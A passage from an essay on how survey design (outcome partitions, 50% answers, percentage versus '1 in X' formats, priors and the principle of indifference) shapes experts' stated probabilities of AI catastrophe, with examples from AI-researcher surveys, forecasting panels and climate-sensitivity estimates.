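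Knowledge seems to lower λ, as the two stock indices suggest. Fox, Bardolet and Lieb describe another test, in which people watched shapes flash on a screen and then estimated how often each had appeared. The estimates leaned towards an even split, and more practice reduced this bias but did not remove it. AI experts have no past cases of advanced AI to learn from. They know far more about the technology than the students knew about Jakarta, but it is unclear how much that helps them predict the long-run fate of humanity.

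*The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* gives a different explanation of the same pattern. In this model, people judge a probability by recalling or imagining cases and combining them with a prior that treats all outcomes alike. If the prior counts for α imaginary cases of each outcome and the person recalls or imagines n cases, the judged probability has the same form as Clemen and Ulu's formula, with λ = Kα/(n + Kα). People who know more have a larger n and so a smaller λ.

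On this account, the pull towards 1/K is a reasonable response to thin evidence rather than a failure to adjust, though whether equal probabilities are the right response to ignorance is a separate philosophical question. The account also implies that λ grows with the number of outcomes listed. With α = 1 and n = 10, λ is 0.17 for two outcomes, 0.33 for five and 0.50 for ten. The two-partition calculation assumes a constant λ, so it would be somewhat inaccurate if this account is right.

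### The survey of AI researchers

Grace and colleagues' survey contains something close to a second division of the outcomes. After the five-outcome question, each respondent received one of three questions about extinction. The most general asked how likely it is that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), which reused the question with an audience at Harvard, reports that the mean answer of the 1,321 researchers who received it in the original survey was 16.2%. The mean for "extremely bad" in the five-outcome question was 9%.

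If we treat the two questions as the same event under two partitions, the starting points are 50% and 20%. The formula then gives λ = (16.2 − 9)/(50 − 20) = 0.24 and s = (9 − 4.8)/0.76, or about 5.5%. If these values were right, the list would account for about 3.5 of the reported 9 percentage points. Applying the same correction to all five means for 2023 raises the ratio of the largest to the smallest from 3.2 to 5.8, so the distribution would still be wide but much further from flat.

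The calculation is only an illustration, because the questions differ in more than how they divide the outcomes. Only the five-outcome question told respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform people at every task. If extinction is mainly a danger from such machines, this difference should have made the answers to the extinction question lower, not higher. But the extinction question also counted permanent disempowerment, which some respondents may not regard as extremely bad.

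Wording may matter even when the outcomes are divided the same way. Another of the three questions asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by *human inability to control* future AI. This is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so it can't be more likely than the general case. Yet 51% of respondents gave it at least 10%, compared with 47% for the general question. Different people answered the two questions, so a gap of this size could be due to chance.

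The medians are harder to reconcile with λ = 0.24. Under the formula, a respondent with that value would answer at least 12% (half of 0.24) when asked about extinction alone. The median answer was 5%, the same as for "extremely bad" on the list of five. If the formula describes the respondents at all, at least half of them must have had a λ of 0.10 or less.

A minority of respondents could still account for the gap between the means. Suppose 24% had no view and relied entirely on the even split, while the rest ignored it. The first group would write 50% for the single question and 20% for each line of the list. This would make the single question's mean 0.24 × 30 = 7.2 points higher, which is exactly the observed gap, and could leave the medians unchanged. This is an extreme case, but the published percentages are consistent with up to about 28% of respondents having given exactly flat answers.

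The same people answered both questions, so their individual answers could show why the two means differ. If those who wrote 20% on the list tended to write 50% for extinction alone, the likely cause is the partition, or a habit of writing 50% for "no idea". If the high answers on the single question came from people who had also given high answers on the list, the means probably differ for some other reason.

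### Scales with five levels of severity

The harm scale in the Delphi study of AI risks also had five levels, so the starting point for "catastrophic" is again 20%. With the decision analysts' λ of 0.25, an expert who saw no chance of catastrophe would still write 5%. The panel's mean for catastrophic harm was at least 5% for all 24 risks even with mitigations, so the lowest of these means could in principle come from the scale alone.

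The highest figures depend less on how the outcomes were divided. When the evidence itself supports a probability near 20%, the even split doesn't move the answer, whatever λ is. The two highest risks had about 21% on "catastrophic" and a mean severity of 3.49. An even split gives a mean of 3, so the list of outcomes can't have produced these results by itself. If the experts' evidence also put about 20% on "catastrophic", its mean severity could be at most 4.2, with all the remaining probability on "severe". Mixing that 4.2 with the even split's 3 gives 3.49 when λ is about 0.6, so λ can't have been higher than that.

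Merging two levels of the scale could move a risk across the Delphi study's 10% line. Take an expert with λ = 0.25 whose evidence supports a 5% chance of catastrophe. On the five-level scale, the expert writes 8.75%. If the designers merged "negligible" and "minor", the starting point would rise from 20% to 25% and the same expert would write 10%, although nothing about catastrophe had changed.

Comparisons between answers on the same scale are more reliable. If λ is the same for both answers, subtracting one from the other cancels the term λ/K and leaves only the factor 1 − λ. The ranking of the risks is then correct, but the gaps between them are too small. For example, if mitigations lower a stated probability from 10% to 5% and λ is 0.25, the experts' evidence supports a fall of 6.7 percentage points. A regulator can therefore rely on such a survey more for judging which risks are worse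 and whether a measure helps than for judging how likely a catastrophe is.

### Ways to reduce the effect

The most direct remedy is to use several partitions. A survey could randomly give some respondents the usual five outcomes, others a list with "extremely bad" split into two, and others a single yes-or-no question, all with the same wording and conditions. The partition is not a problem if the answers agree, and if they differ, the formula gives an estimate of λ. That estimate needs large groups, because dividing by the difference between the starting points magnifies sampling error. With starting points of 50% and 20%, an error of three percentage points in the gap between the means changes λ by 0.1.

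Giving every version to the same people would require fewer respondents, but their earlier answers may influence later ones. In *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys*, Prava, Clemen and colleagues (2016) added this effect to the model, making a stated probability a mix of the expert's own view, the even split and two earlier answers. In two sets of expert data, they found that the size of the bias depended on the order of the questions and whether they shared a screen. Careful design did not remove the bias, so they recommend estimating it and correcting for it. In the AI researchers' survey, carryover may have kept the 16.2% closer to the 9% than it would otherwise have been.

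Clemen and Ulu's remedy relies on *interior additivity*, which holds when the probability of a middle part of a scale is the same whichever pair of larger ranges is used to calculate it. Their formula has this property. Suppose an expert's evidence supports probabilities of 20% for "severe" harm and 10% for "catastrophic" harm, and λ is 0.25. Asked whether harm will be at least severe, yes or no, the expert answers 12.5% + 0.75 × 30% = 35%. Asked whether it will be catastrophic, the expert answers 12.5% + 0.75 × 10% = 20%. The difference is 15 points, or 0.75 × 20%, because the 12.5% that comes from the pull towards an even split cancels in the subtraction.

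"Catastrophic" is at the end of the scale, so there is no higher threshold to subtract, and correcting the expert's answer takes one more question. Asked directly about "severe" harm, the same expert would answer 27.5%, which is 12.5 points more than the subtraction gave. That excess is λ/2, so λ is 0.25, and the 20% for catastrophe becomes (20 − 12.5)/0.75 = 10%. Clemen and Ulu call their evidence for the method preliminary, and they developed it for continuous quantities. The example also assumes that people treat each question as having exactly two outcomes, but a third of the participants in the replication's Sunday question apparently did not.

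Surveys can also avoid lists by asking for percentiles, as the LEAP panel does. Respondents then state no probabilities, so a pull toward an even split can't distort them. This works for deaths or financial losses, but "good for humanity" has no unit. Asking for percentiles also changes the answers. Grace and colleagues asked half of their respondents how likely machines were to outperform people at every task by certain years, and the 50% point was 34 years away. They asked the other half in how many years the chance would reach certain levels, and the 50% point was 17 years away. Nobody knows which figure is closer to what the researchers believe. Asking for a range of probabilities doesn't avoid partition dependence, since *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports it in lower and upper bounds too.

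Paying people for accuracy may not remove partition dependence. *How psychological framing affects economic market prices in the lab and field* (Sonnemann, Camerer and colleagues, 2013) found signs of it in horse-race betting and in prediction markets for economic statistics, where participants risk their own money.

The hardest case is when experts divide up the future differently in their own minds. Given the same five outcomes, one researcher may treat them as equally likely and start from 20% for "extremely bad". Another may first divide the future into good, neutral and bad, then split the bad third in two, and start from 17%. A third researcher may think only of whether humanity survives, and start from 50%. *Combining the Opinions of Experts Who Partition Events Differently* (Bordley, 2009) addresses this problem.

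An experiment that Fox, Bardolet and Lieb describe suggests that such groupings matter. Business students divided savings first between two vendors and then among the vendors' funds. The median share for real estate was 38% when it was one vendor's only fund, and 20% or 24% when the same vendor also offered another fund. If AI experts group outcomes in a similar way, K is not necessarily the number of lines on the form, and a correction that assumes it is will be wrong for some experts. Survey designers would have to ask experts how they grouped the outcomes before estimating λ.

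## Do experts mean the numbers they write down?

Even if every expert divided up the future in the same way, the numbers they write on a survey form might not be credences. An expert may write 50% to mean "I have no idea", or 5% to mean "unlikely, but possible". Averaging such answers as if they were credences can give a result that looks flatter than the experts' beliefs, or shows a larger risk than most of them have in mind.

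### "Fifty-fifty" and round numbers

When surveys ask the public about fairly unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer, a suspicious number of people answer exactly 50%. Fischhoff and De Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, traced this "blip" to questions that made people come up with a number themselves. It vanished when people could choose from a scale with explicit options. In interviews, people who thought aloud while answering often said "fifty-fifty" to express uncertainty, with no number in mind.

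A few people who write 50% because they have no idea can distort the mean. Suppose 90 out of 100 people think a catastrophe has a 2% chance, and the other 10 have no idea and write 50%. The median is 2%, but the mean is (90 × 2 + 10 × 50)/100 = 6.8%, more than three times the estimate given by everyone who has a view.

In *Measuring risk perceptions*, Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012) asked 1,020 people to judge the probability that they would live or die in the next ten years, then to say whether they had given a good estimate or did not know the chances. People gave the "don't know" explanation more often for 50% than for other numbers. Answers explained this way were also less strongly related to people's age, illnesses and visits to specialists, so they contained less information about the actual risk. Some people who answer 50% do mean even odds, though, and *What can we learn from the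 fifties?*, a paper on survey data in economics, describes only some of the 50s as probably uninformative.

*What Number is “Fifty‐Fifty”?* (Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues, 2002) offers two corrections for answers that researchers have already collected. Both estimate how many people would have answered 50% on a numeric scale, then redistribute the excess over other numbers. This removes the blip at 50% and corrects the shape of the distribution, but it may not correct the average. Earlier comparisons of the two formats suggest that people who would write an empty 50% in a blank space will choose almost any number on a scale from 0 to 100. If the ten people with no view in the example above choose evenly, their mean is still 50%, and the overall mean is still 6.8%.

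A later experiment is more encouraging about scales. *Measuring Subjective Probabilities* (Bruine de Bruin and Carman, 2018) randomly assigned 5,366 Dutch adults to answer in a blank space, on a visual scale, or on a visual scale that magnified the area around their answer. Both scales reduced the number of answers at 0%, 50% and 100%, especially among people who were less skilled with numbers. Where the formats differed in how well answers matched people's health behaviour, the scales did slightly better. That would be surprising if the scales had only replaced 50s that people didn't mean with random numbers.

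Some of the 50% answers may instead come from rounding, which affects every other answer too. In interviews for *Responses to provision of personalised cancer risk information*, members of the public said what level of risk they would consider high. Four figures (10%, 20%, 5% and 1%) made up over half of the answers, and over half of the participants were unclear about why they had chosen their number.

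AI researchers seem to round as well. All ten medians from the 2022 and 2023 surveys are multiples of 5. A respondent who uses only multiples of 5 can't acknowledge any chance of an extremely bad outcome without giving it at least 5%, and 5% is the median answer. Rounding can also hide change. A credence that rises from 3% to 7% appears as 5% throughout, so the constant median from 2016 to 2023 doesn't show that opinions stayed the same.

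Round numbers also make results sensitive to how a threshold is worded. An answer of exactly 10% counts towards "at least 10%" but not "more than 10%". Grace and colleagues use both phrases for the same results on human extinction. Only "at least" can be right for all of them, because one of the shares is 51%. If 51% of respondents had answered more than 10%, the median would be above 10%, but they report medians of 5% or 10%.

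### From the public to experts

Most of the evidence on empty 50s comes from the general public. Experts may give fewer of them, since people with low numeracy give the most and AI researchers have quantitative training. But the 2012 study also found that less numerate people answered "50%" more often because they more often did not know the chances. An expert who is excellent at mathematics but has no idea how advanced AI will turn out might do the same. Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues evidently thought experts could give empty 50s too, because they applied their corrections to answers from specialists in groundwater pollution and in bioremediation, which uses living organisms to clean up pollution.

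Experts' numbers are informative about the near future. The Forecasting Research Institute scored forecasts on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, and both experts and superforecasters did substantially better than educated members of the public. But both groups underestimated AI progress, and accuracy over three years is only weak evidence that forecasts of humanity's long-run future are accurate.

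### Percentages and "1 in X"

The largest known effect of answer format on extinction forecasts comes from work connected with the Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together superforecasters and experts on threats to humanity from June to October 2022 (Forecasting Research Institute, *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*). For comparison, the institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, first asking them for percentages.

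It then surveyed the same people again and showed them ten reference events with known odds, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), being killed by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). This time, respondents had to fill in the X in "1 in X".

| Public's median estimate | As a percentage | As "1 in X", with reference events |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction by 2100 | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million |
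| Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million |

The estimate for extinction from any cause fell by a factor of 750,000. The percentages had looked reasonable because they lay between the superforecasters' medians (1% for any cause and 0.38% for AI) and the experts' medians (6% and 3%).

Each format probably biases answers in its own direction. People usually see percentages near the middle of the scale, as in election forecasts, and the smallest whole percentage above zero is 1%. They see "1 in X" used for lotteries and freak accidents. Someone who thinks extinction is possible but extremely unlikely could therefore write 1% on a form that asks for a percentage and 1 in 10 million on a form that asks for "1 in X".

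The reference events may also have lowered the answers. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, describes a follow-up in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). When the institute removed the rarest events from the list, several people again chose the lowest number available. Karger says they may have been badly calibrated, or may simply have wanted to say that the risk was very low.

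The institute changed the notation and added the reference events at the same time, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. Separating them would take four groups, one for each combination of format and common or rare reference events. The notation does affect how large a probability feels. Sirota, a psychologist, describes evidence that "1 in 12" seems more probable to people than the equivalent "3 in 36". Pighin (2023) adds that people find the "1 in X" format hard to calculate with. If "1 in X" makes a chance feel larger, respondents may choose a bigger X to compensate, but this could hardly explain a factor of several hundred thousand.

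By September 2024, the institute had not tried the second format on experts or superforecasters. Grace and colleagues suggest that AI researchers may be less susceptible than the public. They note that respondents who had thought more about AI risk, and so had more practice with small probabilities, gave higher probabilities of extremely bad outcomes. This is weak reassurance, because the paper's breakdowns conflict on this point.

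Tiny probabilities written as 1% or 5% can account for only part of the researchers' reported 9% average. In 2023, 38% of respondents gave the extremely bad outcome at least 10%, including about one in ten who gave it at least 25%. Even if every answer below 10% meant zero, the mean would be at least about 0.10 × 25 + 0.28 × 10 = 5.3%.

That limit assumes that people who answer 10% or more mean the number literally. Karger recalls a podcast in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI and put the chance of it causing human extinction at around 15%. Some people may use even a two-digit percentage to mean "low".

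### A vote share reported as a probability

Experts' answers can also be misread after they are collected. For example, LEAP has a forecast of the share of panelists who will choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match for AI progress. The forecast is 28% for slow progress and 23% for rapid, which leaves 49% for moderate. The Forecasting Research Institute's report and public announcement first presented these vote shares as probabilities, including "a 23% chance" of rapid progress. A footnote described yet another question, about the *probability* that panelists would choose each scenario.

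Critics on an online forum noticed the mismatch and worked through an example. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. The expert also thinks that the panel will choose "rapid" with a probability of 90% if progress has been rapid, and 20% if it hasn't. The probability that the panel chooses "rapid" is then

0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 = 0.207 + 0.154 ≈ 36%

The actual question was about a share of votes. If we treat the 90% and 20% as shares, the expert expects "rapid" to get 90% of the vote in one case and 20% in the other. The best single answer depends on the scoring rule. If the penalty is the square of the error, as it was in LEAP, the best answer is the probability-weighted average of the two shares, which is again 36%. If the penalty is the size of the error, the best answer is 20%, because the expert thinks that share is more likely.

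| What the form asks about rapid progress | Best answer from the same expert |
|---|---|
| How likely is it? | 23% |
| How likely is the panel to choose it? | 36% |
| What share of the panel will choose it (squared error)? | 36% |
| What share of the panel will choose it (absolute error)? | 20% |

Readers also can't work backwards from the published 23% to a belief about AI, because the result depends on the vote shares the expert expected in each case. If an expert expects "rapid" to get a vote share of a after rapid progress and b otherwise, a predicted share of s implies that the expert's probability of rapid progress is (s − b)/(a − b). With a = 90% and b = 20%, a predicted share of 23% implies only a 4% chance of rapid progress. If b is 5% instead, it implies a 21% chance.

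The LEAP figures look nearly flat when misread as probabilities. Their normalised entropy is 0.95, and the largest is only 2.1 times the smallest. But a predicted split in the vote need not reflect uncertainty about AI.

It is also unclear which question the respondents answered. The scenario descriptions made the question three and a half pages long, with no reminder of the wording at the end. One superforecaster later admitted to answering it as an ordinary probability question. People disagreed about the scenarios too. Some respondents thought the slow scenario had already come true, while one critic thought it was so ambitious that it was very unlikely to happen by 2030. The form had no "none of these" option, so a vote for "slow" also covers worlds with less progress than that scenario describes.

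The institute asked about votes because people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, but a vote has a definite result, so the institute can score the forecasts and reward accuracy. Karger also argued that it is useful to separate an expert's own view from their view of their peers. Even a panelist who will vote "rapid" whatever happens can usefully predict how everyone else will vote. This was also one of 18 questions, and the report's main findings rested on several pieces of evidence.

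These are good reasons to include the question, but a vote share is still not a probability. By early December 2025 the institute had corrected the report and the announcement, which now give the 23% as the share of panelists whom the average expert expects to choose "rapid". The critics proposed asking experts separately for their own probability of each scenario and for a prediction about the panel. Only the prediction would be scored, but the probabilities would show what the experts believe.

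### Tasks, occupations and dates

The survey of AI researchers twice got very different answers to questions that look nearly equivalent. In one case, Grace and colleagues asked when machines could outperform people at every *task* and when they could do so in every *occupation*. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

The gap between the two dates exceeded 60 years in 2016, 2022 and 2023. This is puzzling because an occupation seems to consist of tasks, so machines that outperform people at every task should also be able to do every job. Grace and colleagues don't know why the gap exists. Respondents may think that a job is more than its tasks, in which case both dates could be sincere. The questions also differed. Only the version about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering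 about all occupations, respondents considered four jobs, including surgeon and AI researcher, and then named one that they thought would be among the last to become automatable. Thinking about a hard case first may have led them to give later dates.

A third method gives a result closer to the earlier date. The researchers estimated how far their own area of AI had come towards human-level performance since they began working in it. Extending that rate of progress gave a median of 19 more years, compared with 24 for all tasks and 93 for all occupations. This is only slight evidence for the earlier date, because an area of AI research is much narrower than everything people do.

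The other gap appears between answers about the same milestone. As the previous section described, the 50% point for all tasks was 17 years away when respondents gave years and 34 when they gave probabilities. The 2047 forecast combines both groups, and the 17-year gap between them is larger than the combined forecast's 13-year shift between 2022 and 2023.

That movement still appears to be real. Grace and colleagues found a statistically significant shift when they compared only respondents who supplied years, which kept the format the same across both surveys. Even the later of the two 2023 figures, 34 years, was below the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years. Changes between surveys that use the same format are therefore better evidence than the dates themselves.

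Answers about extinction varied less with wording. The median for each of the three versions of that question was either 5% or 10%. But respondents gave a probability in the same form for all three, so we can't tell whether a "1 in X" format would have produced a very different answer.

### Checks on single answers

Requiring probabilities to add up to 100% catches few of these problems. A respondent with no view can give 50% to extinction and 50% to survival, or 20% to each of five outcomes, and still meet the requirement.

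A follow-up question would reveal more about what experts mean by their numbers. In the 2018 Dutch survey, half of the respondents had to explain some of their answers by choosing one of four statements. Two described the number as a relatively good estimate. The others were "I actually have no idea about the chances" and "No one can know the chances". For a flat answer about AI, these options would help to distinguish between a considered estimate, personal ignorance, and a belief that the evidence can't support any particular number. Researchers could then report the average with and without the respondents who had no idea.

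Surveys could also let people decline to give a number. *Dismissing “Don’t Know” Responses to Perceived Risk Survey Items Threatens the Validity* points out that some people have not formed any view of a risk when a researcher asks about it. Requiring a percentage hides this. Other experts may have a view too vague for one number and could give a range instead.

For small probabilities, a two-step scale avoids some of the bias of both percentages and "1 in X". Everyone first answers on an ordinary scale from 0 to 100%, and only those who answer between 0 and 1% see an enlarged version of that range. Critics said that showing the enlarged range to everyone pushed answers towards low probabilities. According to Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018), the two-step scale produces fewer answers of exactly zero, and the answers better predict people's attitudes and reported behaviour.

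Survey designers can test formats on rare events whose frequency they know, such as deaths from lightning or wasp stings. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that in early results from a few hundred people, some formats produced more accurate answers than others. An AI survey could include several such items and randomly assign the format. If one format produced more accurate answers on these items, that would be a reason to prefer it for questions about extinction, though people may judge unprecedented events differently.

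A survey can ask the same person two questions whose answers should be related, then ask about any gap. A researcher who expects machines to master every task by 2047 but every occupation only by 2116 could then explain the difference or revise one of the dates. To show the effect of rounding, a survey could report the share of respondents above 7% and the share above 12%. The difference would show how many answers are at 10%, which can't be seen from a single threshold at 10%.

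## When does an even spread express knowledge, and when ignorance?

Suppose an expert gives 20% to each of five outcomes and means every number. That would be the right forecast for a five-sided die that has landed equally often on each side in thousands of rolls. Many people would also give it if they knew nothing about a question with five possible answers. The rolls are evidence that the sides are equally likely, whereas the person who knows nothing just has no reason to prefer any answer.

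### The principle of indifference

The usual justification for an even split without evidence is the *principle of indifference*, under which alternatives are equally probable for a person who knows no reason to favour any of them. Keynes (1921) coined the name but credited the rule to James Bernoulli. With K alternatives, each gets a probability of 1/K. This is the ignorance prior, and survey answers tend to drift towards it.

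*Indifference to Anti-Humean Chances* distinguishes a weak and a strong version of the principle. Keynes and the philosopher Roger White defend the weak version, which requires equal credence only when the evidence bears on each alternative in the same way. Richard Pettigrew defends the strong version, which also requires equal credence when a person has no evidence about the alternatives. The weak version is enough to justify equal credences for the die, but justifying them for a person who knows nothing about the question takes the strong version.

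Keynes showed that the strong version leads to contradictions. Someone who knows nothing about a book's colour would give "it is red" a probability of 1/2, because it either is or isn't. The same reasoning gives 1/2 to black and 1/2 to blue, but three colours that exclude one another can't each have a probability of 1/2. Similarly, someone who knows nothing about the size of countries has no reason to think a stranger more likely to live in any one of France, Great Britain and Ireland than in another. If all three are equally probable, the stranger is twice as likely to live in the British Isles (Great Britain and Ireland) as in France. But if that person had compared France directly with the British Isles, the same reasoning would have made those two equally probable.

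Keynes kept the principle but added two conditions. First, the relevant evidence must be symmetrical, and deciding what is relevant takes judgment. Colour is irrelevant when someone draws balls from an urn by hand, but it matters when they use a magnet and only the black balls are iron. Second, no alternative may be divisible into further possibilities of the same form.

A card puzzle shows how Keynes's conditions work. Two cards from different packs lie face down, and the first one turned over is black. If "both black", "both red" and "one of each" were equally probable at the start, the chance that the other card is black is 2/3. If each card was independently as likely to be black as red, the chance is 1/2. The conditions give 1/2, because "one of each" can happen in two ways and each of the other cases in only one.

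The outcomes in the survey of AI researchers fail Keynes's test. "Extremely bad" covers human extinction and might also cover permanent disempowerment, each of which is an extremely bad outcome. On Keynes's version of the principle, having no reason to favor one outcome over another can't justify assigning 20% to each of the five. An expert would need evidence that supports them equally.

The physicist E. T. Jaynes offered a more general rule, *maximum entropy*. Of all the distributions that fit what a person knows, it selects the one with the highest entropy. He argued that any other would assume information the person doesn't have. If the person knows only that the probabilities add up to 100%, the result is an even split, though any further knowledge can change it.

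For example, suppose someone knows only that the mean severity of a risk is 3.49 on a scale from 1 to 5, as it was for the two highest risks in the Delphi study. The maximum-entropy distribution then has the form

p_k = rᵏ / (r + r² + r³ + r⁴ + r⁵)

and a mean of 3.49 requires r to be about 1.286. This gives 11%, 15%, 19%, 24% and 31% for the five levels. The panel itself put only about 21% on the catastrophic level, so its answers contain information that the mean leaves out. Maximum entropy can use partial knowledge in this way, but it still depends on how the question lists the outcomes.

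### The cube factory

Van Fraassen's *Indifference* (1989) has the best-known example of the problem. A factory makes iron cubes with edges of up to 2 cm. What is the probability that a cube's edge is no longer than 1 cm? We can ask the same question in terms of the area of a side or the volume of the cube.

| Quantity | Possible range | The cube is small if | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge length | up to 2 cm | length is at most 1 cm | 1/2 |
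| Area of a side | up to 4 cm² | area is at most 1 cm² | 1/4 |
| Volume | up to 8 cm³ | volume is at most 1 cm³ | 1/8 |

All three rows describe the same cubes, but spreading probability evenly over length, area or volume gives three different answers. Calling length the natural quantity doesn't help, because if a factory weighed out the iron before casting it, there would be more reason to use volume.

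Jaynes replied by looking for symmetries in the problem itself. The answer shouldn't depend on whether someone measures in centimetres or inches, and for positive quantities only one distribution has this property. It makes the probability of a value between a and b proportional to ln b − ln a. If a cube's edge is between 1 and 3 cm, the probability that it is at most 2 cm is ln 2 / ln 3, or 63%. The same cube's face area is between 1 and 9 cm², and the probability that it is at most 4 cm² is ln 4 / ln 9, also 63%. The two descriptions now agree, but the method can't handle ranges that reach down to zero, as the one in the original question does.

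Jaynes's method also fails on other problems. Suppose a glass holds 10 cc of wine and water, with at least 1 cc of each. The method gives a 27% probability that at least half is water when applied to water's share of the total, but 50% when applied to the ratio of wine to water. Van Fraassen concludes that no rule of this kind can fix probabilities before there is evidence. Jaynes conceded that "complete ignorance" is too vague to determine a starting distribution.

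In *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, Shackel describes two ways to resolve a similar puzzle about random lines across a circle. One is to say that the question combines several problems. The other, Jaynes's, is to show that it has a single answer. If the question does combine several problems, a person who knows nothing still can't assign a probability, because they can't tell which problem they face.

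The principle has had one striking success. In the eighteenth century, Buffon considered a needle dropped on a floor with parallel lines two needle lengths apart. He assumed that every position and every angle was equally likely, and calculated a 1/π chance, or about 32%, that the needle would cross a line. Experiments agree closely. But spreading probability evenly over the distance between the needle's two ends, measured at right angles to the lines, instead of over its angle, gives 25%. There are good geometrical reasons to prefer Buffon's version, since the 25% answer assumes that the way needles land depends on which way the lines run. More throws can also test that choice, whereas nobody can rerun the arrival of advanced AI to find out which description of the outcomes should be given an even spread.

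White's defence is the most direct, because it blames the paradoxes on false judgments of symmetry and not on the principle. In the cube factory, the argument needs two claims. The first is that the evidence for "area up to 1" is on a par with the evidence for "area from 1 to 4", since these correspond to the two halves of the range of lengths. The second is that the evidence for "area up to 1" is on a par with the evidence for "area from 1 to 2". Together, they imply that there is no more reason to believe "from 1 to 4" than "from 1 to 2", even though the wider range contains the narrower one. This is absurd even without assigning probabilities, so at least one of the claims must be false.

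*Impermissive Bayesianism* argues that White's defence fails, and critics can also deny that evidence always allows such comparisons. Even if White is right, the defence is of little use to an expert with no evidence, because it shows that some judgment of symmetry is wrong but not which one. Other philosophers have tried to avoid the paradoxes by allowing imprecise credences, an approach that Eva (2019) also examines in *Principles of Indifference*.

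### A uniform prior in climate science

Climate scientists faced a version of the cube problem with consequences for policy. *Climate sensitivity* is the eventual warming from doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide. Researchers often estimate it with Bayes' theorem, which combines a *prior*, the distribution before seeing the data, with a measure of how well each possible value explains the data. Many chose a uniform prior, which gives equal probability to equal intervals of sensitivity, to show what the data implied for someone with no previous view.

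A uniform prior on climate sensitivity expresses a strong view. If it runs from 0 to 20°C, it gives a 70% probability to a sensitivity above 6°C before any data come in. Whether a prior is uniform also depends on which quantity is used. Sensitivity is inversely proportional to climate feedback, which is roughly the extra heat the planet sheds for each degree of warming, so a prior that is uniform in one is far from uniform in the other.

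Suppose sensitivity is between 1 and 10°C, and the data are ten times as likely if sensitivity is below 6°C as if it is above.

| Prior | Chance of more than 6°C before the data | After the data |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform in sensitivity | 44% | 7.4% |
| Uniform in feedback | 7.4% | 0.8% |

Both rows use the same data, but their final probabilities differ by a factor of nine. A policymaker who takes precautions against any disaster with a chance above 5% would act on the first result but not the second.

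*On the generation and interpretation of probabilistic estimates of climate sensitivity* (Annan and Hargreaves, 2011) argued that this was happening in real research. According to the abstract, reprinted in Curry's *Probabilistic(?) estimates of climate sensitivity* (2011), most recent estimates had put significant probability on extremely high values, such as more than 5% on a sensitivity above 6°C. Annan and Hargreaves called the properties of the uniform prior unacceptable. With priors they considered reasonable, there was only a 5% chance that sensitivity exceeded a value close to 4°C. The "long fat tail" of high values "simply disappears", they wrote in a passage quoted by Skeptical Science, and this strongly affects estimates of the economic damage from climate change.

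The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change used a uniform prior for climate sensitivity in its 2007 assessment. *Paper justifying AR4’s use of a uniform prior for estimating climate sensitivity* (2014), a post on Climate Audit, a blog critical of mainstream climate research, disputes the 2005 paper that justified this choice. The 2005 paper argued that nobody could rule out high sensitivity combined with rapid ocean heat uptake. According to the post, that combination would have warmed the oceans more than measurements allow. The post credits Annan and Hargreaves with the earlier objection to the prior itself.

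The dispute showed that a uniform prior on climate sensitivity was not a neutral way to express ignorance. It didn't show that high sensitivity is impossible, or that a narrower prior is always better. A prior that concentrates on moderate values can hide a real danger if the people who chose it were overconfident. Researchers still have to report how much the choice of prior matters. In a 2024 preprint, Dorheim, Mu and colleagues used a simple climate model to measure how different priors for sensitivity widen the range of projected temperatures for 2081–2100.

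With enough data, people who start from different priors end up with similar answers. Climate scientists have temperature records and evidence from past climates. Forecasters of AI's long-run effects have no such record, so their priors probably matter more.

### How much evidence lies behind the number

Keynes called the amount of relevant evidence behind a probability its *weight*. Favourable evidence raises the probability of a claim and unfavourable evidence lowers it, but both add weight. Peden (2018) prefers Keynes's phrase "weight of argument", because lawyers use "weight of evidence" for the balance between the two sides.

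In Keynes's example, one urn contains black and white balls in equal numbers. In a second urn, the proportion is unknown, and each ball is as likely to be black as white. The probability of drawing a white ball is 1/2 for both, but the weight is greater for the first urn.

More evidence can make a distribution wider. In another of Keynes's examples, a quantity might be any whole number from 5 to 9, and then new evidence rules out 6 and 7. The weight of evidence has increased, but the remaining probability is more spread out. Similarly, an AI expert who expects AI to have moderate effects, like most technologies, might start with 5%, 20%, 50%, 20% and 5% across five outcomes. Strong evidence that the effects will be unusually large, for better or worse, could then move the expert to 20% for each outcome, a flat answer based on more evidence than the first.

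The philosopher James Joyce later distinguished three features of evidence. *Balance* is how far it favours one claim over another, *weight* is how much of it there is, and *specificity* is how well it discriminates between the alternatives. An expert could have plenty of evidence that advanced AI will transform society, but hardly any about whether that will be good or bad. All four people in the table could assign 20% to each of the five outcomes.

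| Situation | Balance | Weight | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows that a five-sided die is fair | Even | High | High |
| Has detailed arguments for all five outcomes, which offset one another | Even | High | High |
| Knows AI well, but has little evidence on which outcome it will lead to | Even | High | Low |
| Has never studied the question | Nothing to weigh | Low | Low |

Low specificity is a reason to doubt that any single number is appropriate, and some philosophers, including Joyce, would use a range instead. Low weight suggests that further research could change the probability a lot. Keynes thought it natural to collect more evidence before acting on a probability with little weight, but he found no principle for deciding when to stop and was unsure how much weight mattered in practice.

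### How flat forecasts score

Forecasting tournaments reward accuracy with *proper scoring rules*, under which forecasters expect to do best by reporting their true credences. A common one is the Brier score. For a question with K outcomes it is

B = (p₁ − o₁)² + (p₂ − o₂)² + … + (p_K − o_K)²

where o is 1 for the outcome that happens and 0 for the others. Lower scores are better, with 0 for a perfect forecast and 2 for complete certainty in the wrong outcome.

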